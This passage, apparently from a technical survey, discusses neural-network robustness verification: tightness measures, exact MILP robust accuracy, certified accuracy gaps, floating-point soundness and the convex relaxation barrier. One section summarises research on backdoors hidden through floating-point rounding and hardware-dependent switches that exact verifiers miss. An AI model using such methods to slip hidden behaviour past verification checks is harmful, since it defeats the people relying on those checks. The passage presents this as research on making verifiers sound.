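- At (0, 0.3) only a is active, so nothing can cancel and the tightness is 1.
- At (1, 0) all three neurons are active. The margin is 1.5 − x₁, with a half-width of ε, but IBP adds up contributions of 5ε, and the tightness is 0.2.

The local version does not exist at (0, 0), because the inputs to a and b are exactly zero there and the slightest change switches them.

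The local value is an approximation at any practical radius, since some neurons change state inside the box. Mao and colleagues compared it with the true tightness, computed with MILP, on a small convolutional network for MNIST trained at radius 0.05 with either PGD or IBP. The mean relative error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and rose to 2.2% at 0.1. That is accurate enough for most comparisons between networks, where tightness can differ by factors of ten or more.

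However, the check covers only one small architecture, and the argument for the approximation is that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii researchers typically study. But among Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks at radius 0.1, the share of possibly unstable neurons ranged from under 1% to about 60%, with the highest share in a network with 500 ReLUs. The local value could be considerably less accurate for a network like that.

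Tightness is also a poor guide to any single certificate. At radius 1 the true margin of the worked network ranges from 0.5 to 2, while IBP bounds it between −2 and 2.5. Part of the excess width is at the upper end, which doesn't affect robustness. Mao and colleagues use tightness mainly to study how a network's width, depth and training affect IBP, and it suits that purpose better than predicting certified accuracy.

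### One input at four radii

For the input (0, 0) of the worked network, the measures give these values for IBP:

| Radius ε | Smallest margin | IBP bound | Slack | Propagation tightness | Robust but unproved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.44 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.33 | yes |
| 1.6 | −0.1 | −4.4 | 4.3 | 0.28 | no |

Slack and tightness get steadily worse as the radius grows. The input counts towards the accuracy gap only from radius 0.5 up to 1.5. At 1.6, IBP's bound is at its worst, but the input is not robust, so failing to certify it does not add to the gap. The radius ratio is one third in every row because it does not depend on the test radius.

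The accuracy gap is the most direct measure of how much robustness an incomplete certificate misses, but it is hard to interpret without the exact robust accuracy and the radius. A gap of 2 points means the certificate misses about 2% of the robust images when 97% of all images are robust, but two thirds of them when only 3% are. The radius ratio better indicates than the accuracy gap does whether a verifier would do equally well at another radius.

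### When the exact solver runs out of time

In an invented example, a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images, and IBP certifies 400 of them. An exact solver with a time limit proves 600 images robust, including those 400, finds counterexamples for 250 and times out on the remaining 50. Exact robust accuracy is therefore between 60% and 65%, depending on how many of those 50 images have adversarial examples. IBP certifies 40%, so its gap is between 20 and 25 percentage points.

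Suppose an attack finds counterexamples for only 230 of the images that the solver refuted. Attack accuracy is then 67%, and using it in place of exact robust accuracy puts the upper limit of the gap at 27 points. Without the solver, the lower limit is 0, because the 400 images that IBP certified might be the only robust ones. The solver lowers the upper limit by 2 points and raises the lower limit by 20, so in this example it narrows the range mostly by proving images robust.

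In general, let N be the number of test images and C the number that the incomplete verifier certifies. Let P be the number for which any sound verifier has found a proof, and F the number that the network misclassifies or for which any method has found a counterexample. Then, counted in images,

P − C ≤ gap ≤ N − F − C

The distance between the limits is N − F − P, the number of unresolved images. In the example F is 350, so the limits are 200 and 250 images.

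The word "any" in the definitions of P and F matters in practice, because an incomplete verifier can improve the reference used to judge it. Tjeng and colleagues gave their MILP solver 1,200 seconds per image, and on the 500-ReLU network it left about a sixth of the 10,000 test images unresolved, so exact robust accuracy at radius 0.1 lay somewhere between 69.19% and 85.64%. A certificate based on semidefinite programming, a tighter but more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation than linear programming, proved 65.23% of the images robust, so its gap was between 4 and 20 percentage points. It also proved 372 of the images on which the MILP solver timed out. Counting these as proved raises the lower limit of the gap to about 7.7 points.

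Splitting the unresolved images in the same proportion as the resolved ones gives only a guess at the gap, whereas the limits are safe. In the invented example, 600 of the 850 resolved images are robust, so this method would count 35 of the 50 unresolved images as robust and give a gap of 23.5 points. But the unresolved images are not a random sample. Solvers tend to time out on images with many unstable neurons, and the unresolved images have also survived an attack, which makes them more likely to be robust or to have adversarial examples only near the test radius. (Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the image's distortion was close to the test radius.)

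Timeouts do not affect a comparison between two incomplete verifiers. If linear bounds certify 520 of the 1,000 images, their gap is between 8 and 13 points, and it is exactly 12 points smaller than IBP's however many of the timed-out images are robust. A study that counts every timeout as a failure and calls the result exact would report the lower limit of 20 points for IBP. A shorter time limit would shrink the reported gap, even with the same network and the same IBP bounds.

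Small test samples add further uncertainty. For a gap of 20 points, the standard error is about 1.3 points with 1,000 images and 4 points with 100. Many exact measurements use small samples because verifying each image takes a lot of computation. With 100 images, the choice of images may well affect the measured gap more than a few timeouts do.

### Exact for which network?

Exact solvers normally ignore the rounding in a deployed network, and most also round their own calculations to a fixed number of binary digits. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a proof about the deployed network has to account for both kinds of rounding.

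In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used floating-point rounding to hide a backdoor from an exact verifier. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴, so computing 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴ + 1 gives 1. They took the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs for which Tjeng and colleagues had found adversarial examples on exactly 4.38% of test images, and added a neuron that works as a switch. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, and the switch works. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch shifts the network's answer by one digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so at radius 0.1 an attacker can always trigger the switch, and the true robust accuracy is 0%. The solver still reported 95.62%, because its calculation loses the 1 and treats the switch as permanently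 off.

In 2025, Szász and colleagues built networks with switches triggered by the computer instead of the image. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in real arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns what a particular machine computes. One switch detects whether the machine uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and the network containing it classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. Another detects the order of additions, which software libraries choose for speed. On one graphics processor, a network with this switch was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them singly.

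Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, complete and incomplete, on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the precision switch and the hardest of three switches based on the order of addition, though none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered the latter. The researchers also prove that even interval arithmetic, carefully rounded outwards, can exclude the value that a machine computes, unless the verifier adds the numbers in a suitable order. They offer no practically sound verifier and expect that one would need strong assumptions about the machine.

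Both of these attacks rely on specially designed weights, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a complete verifier can also be wrong about networks with ordinary trained weights. They chose 32 robust images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and dimmed each one until the solver could only just prove it robust. A brightness change of less than one part in ten million would have made the proof fail. Then they made tiny random changes near the worst point in the box. In 82 of 320 cases, across five implementations of the same network, the running network misclassified an image that the solver had proved it would classify correctly. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness kept it from making this particular error.

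### Whether rounding changes the percentages

Jia and Rinard had to place their images almost exactly on the boundary, and ordinary test images rarely lie there. Suppose, as a rough model, that the smallest margins of 10,000 test images are spread evenly over a range of ten units. About 0.2 images would then have a margin within 0.0001 of zero. Even if margins were a hundred times denser near zero, only about 20 images would fall that close, or 0.2% of the test set.

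Two experiments support an estimate of this size. Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight of the ordinary MNIST network, by up to one part in a billion and then up to one part in a million, and reran the exact solver. No verdict changed for any test image. Changes of up to one part in a thousand moved the adversarial error from 4.38% to 4.37%. For comparison, 32-bit arithmetic rounds a single result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, though such errors accumulate over the layers. The experiment covers only one network, but it tests exact verification directly.

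Murray studied a different kind of certificate, which bounds how fast the margin can change as the input moves, using Euclidean distance. On ordinary 32-bit networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, rounding errors produced false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificates, though it could have missed some. These certificates are loose, so most certified images have margin to spare, whereas an exact solver can certify images with almost none. When the reference is a MILP solver, I would therefore rely more on the result with perturbed weights than on this one.

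Rounding can invalidate several percent of certificates when someone designs the weights to cause this. Murray added large constants to the last hidden layer of each network and subtracted their effect in the output layer, which changes almost nothing in real arithmetic. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the attack then refuted 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. The unmodified networks also produced false certificates with 16-bit numbers, at radii of up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers.

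Rounding more often distorts a measured gap through the incomplete verifier. Some verifiers widen their bounds to cover every possible rounding error in the deployed network, and the widening can be much larger than the errors themselves. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly certified 41.26% of test images with 64-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit version, which has to allow for much larger errors, certified 0.02%. Subtracting 0.02% from an exact solver's figure would give a gap of more than 40 points that had almost nothing to do with how DeepPoly relaxes a ReLU. A fair measurement of looseness has to use the same arithmetic, or the same idealisation, for both verifiers.

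Verifying the deployed code itself would avoid the problem, but nobody can yet do this except for small cases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. ESBMC settled at most 162 correctly, with no wrong answers in that configuration and three in another. CBMC settled up to 375 correctly but gave at least 25 wrong answers in every configuration.

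In 2025 the organisers of the yearly verification competition scored the results twice, with and without a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The 2026 rules no longer allow counterexamples outside the box, since a larger box is a different problem and two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. If a counterexample's output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that the fixed software makes these verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the implementation.

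Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 100% of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no other tool could refute any of them. Zhou and colleagues recount that the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. Comparing verdicts image by image catches some of these errors, since an exact solver must never refute an image that a sound incomplete verifier certifies or prove an image that an attack has broken. This comparison cannot catch errors on images that only the exact solver claims to have proved, which are the images that make up the gap.

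## The first exact measurements on trained image classifiers

Early exact measurements on trained image classifiers covered very few images. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran the Reluplex solver on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs each. For each of ten test images, they searched for the nearest image that the network assigns to each of the nine wrong classes. Reluplex finished 38 of these 90 searches in l-infinity distance, and 81 on an adversarially trained network of the same size. Compared with the exact results, a strong attack came within about 12% of the smallest possible distance on average. Adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165 over the 35 searches that finished on both networks. Carlini and colleagues didn't compare the exact distances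 with any certificate.

### Certified radius against true distance

Weng and colleagues made that comparison a few months later, when they introduced Fast-Lin. They used two MNIST networks with 20 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and 100 random test images that the network classified correctly. For each image they aimed at one wrong class, which was either the runner-up, a random class or the class the network thought least likely. They computed certified radii with Fast-Lin and with an LP, using LP bounds for the inputs of every neuron as well, and Reluplex supplied the true distances. (They call the networks "2-layer" and "3-layer" because they count the output layer, so the hidden layers number one and two.)

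| Hidden layers | Wrong class | Fast-Lin | LP | Exact | LP ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0197 | 0.0415 | 0.48 |
| 1 | random | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.41 |
| 1 | least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0462 | 0.1171 | 0.39 |
| 2 | runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0171 | 0.0423 | 0.40 |
| 2 | random | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.36 |
| 2 | least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0326 | 0.1045 | 0.31 |

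Each figure is a mean over the 100 images, so the last column is a ratio of two means. Even the LP certified less than half the true distance in every row, and it certified a smaller fraction when the network had a second hidden layer. Weng and colleagues describe the exact distance as two to three times the certified one, but for Fast-Lin in the last row it is 3.4 times.

Moving from Fast-Lin to the LP closed only 2% to 5% of the gap to the exact value. Almost all the looseness in these two networks therefore comes from the triangle relaxation rather than from the shortcuts that make Fast-Lin fast. The attack came much closer to the exact value than the certificates did. For a random wrong class, its mean distance was 4% above the exact mean with one hidden layer and 19% above with two.

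Fast-Lin needed 3 to 7 milliseconds per image. Reluplex needed between 38 seconds and 6 minutes on the smaller network, and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours on the larger one, which has only 40 ReLUs. So exact distances for a network of useful size needed a faster solver. MILP turned out to be one. An early version of the study by Tjeng and colleagues, Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reports a median of about 19 minutes per search on a network with 72 ReLUs. One of the developers of Reluplex had told them that its median was two to three days on a network of that size. MILP avoids Reluplex's series of runs at different radii and can use the best adversarial example so far to cut its search short. (The two times aren't strictly comparable, because Tjeng and Tedrake minimised the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one.)

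The full study, which Tjeng and colleagues published at ICLR in 2019, reused the two networks and the published bounds of Weng and colleagues and computed the exact distances by MILP. On 100 images, the best fast lower bound under l-infinity distance was again less than half the true distance, and the gap again widened with depth. The finding therefore holds with two different exact solvers, but it rests on two ordinarily trained networks with 20 and 40 ReLUs, so it's fairly weak evidence about the size of the ratio in larger networks.

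### Robust accuracy on the whole test set

The study's larger contribution was to compute exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier, which nobody had done before. Tjeng and colleagues ran the commercial solver Gurobi on a machine with eight virtual processors and allowed it up to 1,200 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

They did this for networks from three kinds of training, each of which already had a published certificate:

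- *LP-trained.* Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, enclose all the outputs that the network can produce over the box in a convex region, and train the network so that the correct class wins everywhere in that region. The network here is a small convolutional network (CNN), meaning that it applies the same small filters all over the picture. It has 4,804 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues used Wong and Kolter's own network for radius 0.1 and trained three more, for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with their public code.
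- *Adversarially trained.* Tjeng and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs on PGD examples at radius 0.15, and then tested it at 0.1. Its certificate came from the verifier in Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*.
- *SDP-trained.* Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs together with a certificate based on semidefinite programming. The certificate guarantees that no attack at radius 0.1 can cause more than 35% test error.

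The study reports errors. For the LP-trained CNN at radius 0.1, for instance, the certified upper bound is 5.82% and the exact error is 4.38%. The table below lists accuracies instead, which are 100% minus the errors. The last column divides the gap between exact and certified robust accuracy by the exact robust accuracy, to give the share of robust images that the certificate missed.

| Network | ε | Certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Gap in points | Robust images missed |
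|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-trained CNN | 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 1.44 | 1.5% |
| LP-trained CNN | 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 6.82 | 7.6% |
| LP-trained CNN | 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 9.24 | 12.5% |
| LP-trained CNN | 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 13.51 | 26.5% |
| Adversarially trained, two hidden layers | 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 5.67 | 6.3% |
| SDP-trained, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 65.23% | 69.19–85.64% | 3.96–20.41 | 5.7–23.8% |

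The first five gaps are exact, but the sixth is a range because of 1,645 timeouts. Counting the certificate's own proofs raises the lower end of that range to about 7.7 points.

Among the LP-trained CNNs, the gap grew from 1.4 to 13.5 points as the radius went from 0.1 to 0.4, and the share of robust images missed grew even faster. The gap grew even though training had minimised the same kind of bound that then produced the certificate. Each radius has its own network, so differences between the networks may explain part of the growth.

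If the gap were computed from accuracy under PGD attack instead of the exact figure, it would be 23.3 points at radius 0.4, nearly ten points too large. At radius 0.1 it would be 1.7 points instead of 1.4, which hardly matters.

### What the rows can't be used for

The rows at radius 0.1 don't show that LP training makes certificates tighter than adversarial training does, even though the gap is 1.4 points for the LP-trained network and 5.7 points for the adversarially trained one. The two networks also differ in architecture and training radius, and, most importantly, their certificates came from different verifiers.

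The verifier in the LP-trained rows is close to Fast-Lin. Wong and Kolter derived their procedure from the dual of the LP, but Weng and colleagues point out that it computes the same layer-by-layer bounds as Fast-Lin. A full LP might well have certified more images, so these four gaps are for linear bound propagation, not the full LP.

The adversarially trained row uses the verifier of Dvijotham and colleagues, who prove that for ReLU networks the best bound their method can reach is the LP bound. But the method approaches that bound by gradient-like steps and can stop at any time with a valid but looser result. The 5.67-point gap is therefore specific to one run, and the LP's gap on the same network could be smaller.

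A fair test of how training affects looseness would run one verifier on networks trained in several ways. There was already some reason to expect an effect. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) state in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that earlier relaxations are loose on networks whose training did not target them. They propose a tighter semidefinite relaxation, which gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without regard to it. Later work solved the LP to optimality on networks trained in several ways, and training on interval bounds has since produced networks on which even IBP is fairly tight.

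The precision of exact verification depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues repeated the measurement on the LP-trained CNN at radius 0.1 with two free MILP solvers. With Cbc, exact robust accuracy lay between 95.18% and 95.70%. With GLPK, which timed out on almost 4% of the images, it lay between 92.70% and 96.50%. GLPK proved fewer images robust than the incomplete certificate, which covered 94.18%.

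### Why some networks could be settled

Tjeng and colleagues also trained a CNN adversarially, with the same architecture as the LP-trained CNN. It has over four times as many unstable neurons per image, and the solver left some of its images unresolved. Tjeng and colleagues collected counts of unstable neurons and solve times for a wide range of networks, of which these are six:

| Network | ε | ReLUs | Possibly unstable per image | Linear programs in the search, mean | Seconds per image, mean |
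|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST CNN, LP-trained | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Small MNIST CNN, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 136 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, SDP-trained | 0.1 | 500 | about 300 | 4,641 | 312 |
| Large MNIST CNN, LP-trained | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 306 | 99 |
| Small CIFAR-10 CNN, LP-trained | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 196 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 residual network, LP-trained | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 41 | 15 |

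The number of ReLUs is a bad predictor of verification time, since the smallest network took the longest. The number of unstable neurons is a better predictor, but the residual network (a deep network that adds the input of a block of layers to that block's output) has by far the most of them and took only 15 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues suggest that a second factor may help to explain this, the number of wrong classes the solver can discard before the search because their highest possible score is below another class's lowest. For the residual network, it could discard 6.9 classes per image on average. This isn't a complete explanation either, because for the LP-trained MNIST CNN at radius 0.4 the solver could discard only 2.7 and still needed just 5 seconds per image, with 173 unstable neurons. I read the table as showing that LP-trained networks usually need little work from the solver,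 for reasons that no single count captures.

The work was also uneven across images, which the averages don't show. On the adversarially trained CNN, at least half of the images needed no splitting, but 5% needed more than 3,500 linear programs and 1% needed more than 20,000. The timeouts come from this small group. On the LP-trained CNN, the solver settled over 95% of the images without splitting. On the SDP-trained network, the median image needed 39 linear programs, so hard images were common. If each timeout used the full 1,200 seconds, timeouts account for about 197 seconds of that network's 312-second average.

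Tjeng and colleagues think robust training produces stable neurons, which keep one state throughout a box, because a robust network has to change little within each box but still needs many bends overall to classify well. All three kinds of training produced a large share of stable neurons. With LP training, that stability also depended closely on the radius. On the CNN trained for radius 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rose sharply once the radius exceeded 0.102, while the other two networks they tested this way showed no such abrupt rise. An exact solver that finishes quickly at the training radius may therefore be slow just beyond it.

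Carlini and colleagues had already noticed that the adversarially trained network was easier to solve, and couldn't explain why. They counted how many neurons changed state between an image and its nearest adversarial example, and found no significant difference between their two networks. But that count covers only two points. A neuron can have the same state at both and still switch elsewhere in the box, and the solver has to account for every neuron that does.

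So far this is a correlation across a handful of networks. Deliberately changing the network gives better evidence. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to have sparse weights (many of them zero), and then to have stable ReLUs as well. Sparsity alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and adding ReLU stability made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

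Tjeng and colleagues had tried a cruder version on the SDP-trained network. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero, and scaled up the rest to compensate. Clean accuracy fell only from 95.82% to 95.78%. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16.5% to 3.2%. Exact robust accuracy was now between 81.74% and 84.97%.

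This result helps estimate the one gap that the study left open. The sparse network's robust accuracy doesn't establish the original's, because they are different networks. But if removing tiny weights changed true robustness as little as it changed clean accuracy, the original network's exact robust accuracy would also be around 82% to 85%. Its semidefinite certificate, at 65.23%, would then understate its robust accuracy by roughly 17 to 20 points, near the upper end of the range that the timeouts allow.

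## The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

On the two small networks of Weng and colleagues, a full LP came only slightly closer to the true distance than Fast-Lin. Salman and colleagues explain why every method that relaxes one layer at a time has the same limit on how tight it can be, and they measured how far that limit is below the true value.

### Why the LP is the ceiling

The smallest margin is the optimal value of an optimisation problem whose variables are the image and the input z and output y of every ReLU. Linear equations relate each z to the outputs of the previous layer, and each z must lie between its bounds l and u. The remaining constraint, y = ReLU(z), is the only hard one, because the points that satisfy it form a bent line, which is not convex.

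A layer-wise relaxation replaces y = ReLU(z) with f(z) ≤ y ≤ F(z), where f is convex and never exceeds the ReLU between l and u, and F is concave and never falls below it there. The relaxed problem is convex and allows every activation the network can produce, so its minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin. If f and F are each a single straight line, the result is Fast-Lin, DeepPoly or CROWN, depending on the slopes. IBP is also a layer-wise relaxation, but it passes only a range for each neuron to the next layer.

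The best f is the highest convex function under the ReLU, which is the ReLU itself. The best F is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together they enclose the triangle. Relaxing a whole layer at once gives no tighter region if each z can vary independently between its l and u, because the smallest convex region around the layer's graph is then the product of the separate triangles.

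The best member of the family computes l and u as Ehlers does, by solving LPs for the lower and upper bounds of each neuron in turn, and then solves another LP for the margin. Below, "full LP" means this procedure. α-CROWN can't give a tighter bound on the margin than the full LP, which already uses the tightest l and u that the triangle relaxation allows.

Dual methods are also limited to the LP bound. They assign a multiplier to each constraint and minimise the margin plus the violations weighted by these multipliers, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues prove that for the relaxed problem the best multipliers give exactly the LP value. The dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues applies multipliers to the original constraints and keeps the ReLU exact, but its bound cannot exceed the LP bound either. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem splits into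 one small problem per neuron: minimise μz − λ·ReLU(z) for z between l and u. This expression is linear in the pair (z, ReLU(z)), and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull. The hull is the triangle, so keeping the ReLU exact does not improve the bound. In the worked network at ε = 1, all these methods give bounds of −0.5 or below, while the true smallest margin is 0.5.

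The convex relaxation barrier is narrower than its name suggests. The triangle is the best relaxation of a ReLU given only the range of its input. The convex hull of all outputs the network can produce on the allowed inputs would give the exact margin, but finding it is as hard as verification. The framework also excludes semidefinite relaxations, methods that relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding it, bounds on how fast the network's output can change, and branch and bound.

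### What the full LP recovers

Salman and colleagues estimate that the full LP would take about 11 days for ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons if one machine solved the linear programs in sequence at ten seconds each. They spread their own computation over 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years.

Their main test used MNIST and an architecture called MLP-B, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. They compared the full LP with a greedy method, the procedure of Wong and Kolter that gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. A MILP solver with a limit of 3,600 seconds supplied the reference. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. Where the solver ran out of time, exact robust accuracy is a range. (The adversarially trained and LP-trained rows each use a network trained for the radius shown, while the normally trained rows all use one network.)

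| Training | ε | Greedy certified accuracy | Full LP certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Gap of the full LP in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22–95.82% | 4.3–5.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62–93.89% | 11.9–17.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63–83.75% | 27.2–45.3 |
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52–89.84% | 12.9–16.3 |
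| Normal | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33–79.57% | 17.0–45.3 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 5.96–46.63% | 3.9–44.6 |
| LP | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 2.8 |
| LP | 0.2 | 58.33% | 62.50% | 63.67% | 1.2 |
| LP | 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 0.3 |
| LP | 0.4 | 12.11% | 16.38% | 16.83% | 0.5 |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the greedy method gives a certified error of 71.34%, and the full LP lowers it to 61.59%. The true error is between 16.25% and 34.37%. So even with the best possible layer-wise relaxation, 27 to 45 of every 100 test images are robust but uncertified. The LP certifies only about a fifth to a quarter of the robust images that the greedy method misses.

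With LP training at the same radius, the certified errors are 18.32% and 17.24%, and the exact error is 14.45%. The architecture, verifier and radius are the same as for the adversarially trained network, so the difference in looseness comes from training, an effect that the early measurements by Tjeng and colleagues could not isolate. LP training didn't sacrifice robustness here either, since the exact robust accuracy of 85.55% is higher than the adversarially trained network could have.

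The greedy method and the full LP can also differ widely in the LP-trained rows. At radius 0.3 the greedy method misses 7.0 points and the full LP only 0.3, so the LP's extra computation removes nearly all the looseness of the greedy bound. At radius 0.1 it removes little more than a quarter.

The results for the normally trained network at radius 0.05 provide almost no evidence about the LP, because the solver left so many images unresolved that the gap could be anywhere from 4 to 45 points.

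### Certified distance against an attack

The second experiment measured the largest radius that each method can certify for an image. Solving the full LP took so much computation that Salman and colleagues used only ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, but they tested much larger networks, including convolutional ones and one with nine hidden layers of 500 ReLUs. No exact solver could handle these networks, so they compared the certified radii with the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded.

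On MNIST, with normal or adversarial training, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the radius certified by the full LP. With LP training, the factor was below 1.5. The worst adversarially trained case was the network with nine layers of 500, where the greedy method certified a mean radius of 0.021, the full LP certified 0.029, and the attack succeeded at 0.129. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues summarise the factor as 1.5 to 2, although the median gaps they list range from about 1.3 to 2.1. The LP-trained network had the smallest gap in only one of the four CIFAR-10 architectures, so the clear advantage of LP training on MNIST does not carry over, at least not with ten images.

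These factors overstate the looseness, because an attack may miss the nearest adversarial example. On the small networks of Weng and colleagues, the attack distance was 4% to 19% too long when the target was a random wrong class. That error is far too small to explain a factor of 4 or 5 but could matter for a factor of 1.3. The LP radii are also coarse, because the search for them stopped within 5% of the greedy radius, and several of the reported LP radii are exactly 5% above the greedy ones. Weng and colleagues, using exact distances and a full LP, found ratios of 2.1 to 3.2, which are inside the range for MNIST.

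### A tighter region for one neuron

In the worked network, constraints that use the ranges of the inputs feeding z improved on the triangle. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives the smallest convex region that takes these ranges into account. Take a neuron y = ReLU(w·x + c). For each input i, let Lᵢ be the end of its range that makes the sum smaller and Uᵢ the end that makes it larger. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of the sum when the inputs in I sit at their L end and all others at their U end. Whenever ℓ(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative if one more input h joins I, the neuron satisfies

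y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(xₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ)

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. These inequalities, with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + c, describe the region completely.

Neuron a of the worked network, where a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), has two such inequalities. With I = {1} and h = 2, ℓ(I) = −ε + ε = 0, which gives a ≤ x₁ + ε. Swapping the two inputs gives a ≤ x₂ + ε, the constraint that helped raise the margin bound to 0 earlier. The triangle's upper line, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, is the average of these two bounds, so it is weaker than the pair.

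A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ such inequalities, but a verifier never has to list them. It can solve the LP, find the inequality that the solution violates most, add it, and solve again. Each search takes time proportional to the number of inputs. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) built dual solvers for graphics processors that work with a small active set of these constraints, and got better bounds than an off-the-shelf solver in about a tenth of the time. They also showed why the triangle's l and u must stay in the problem. Without them, the tightened region can be looser than the triangle, because the separate ranges of a neuron's inputs may permit values of z that earlier computations had excluded.

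*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* tested the idea on the first 1,000 test images for seven networks. In the table, "tightened DeepPoly" adds one better upper line per neuron to fast linear bounds, and "tightened LP" adds three rounds of violated inequalities to the full LP. kPoly relaxes several neurons jointly. The last column counts the images for which an attack failed, some of which may not be robust.

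| Network | ε | DeepPoly | Tightened DeepPoly | Full LP | Tightened LP | kPoly | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST small CNN | 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
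| MNIST large CNN, certified training | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 small CNN, adversarial training | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

On the first five networks, which were not robustly trained, the full LP proved 24% to 38% of the images that survived the attack robust. The tightened LP proved 47% to 67%, a large gain for a method that still relaxes one neuron at a time. Tightened DeepPoly beat the full LP on six of the seven networks, and on the 9×200 network it took 57 seconds per image, compared with 47 minutes for the LP. So the limit is real for triangle relaxations, but getting past it takes fairly little computation. On the last two networks, where the LP already did well, tightening added only 3 to 7 percent more images.

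### Several neurons at once

Multi-neuron relaxations add joint inequalities such as a + b ≤ x₁ + ε, but a real network has far too many groups of neurons to try them all.

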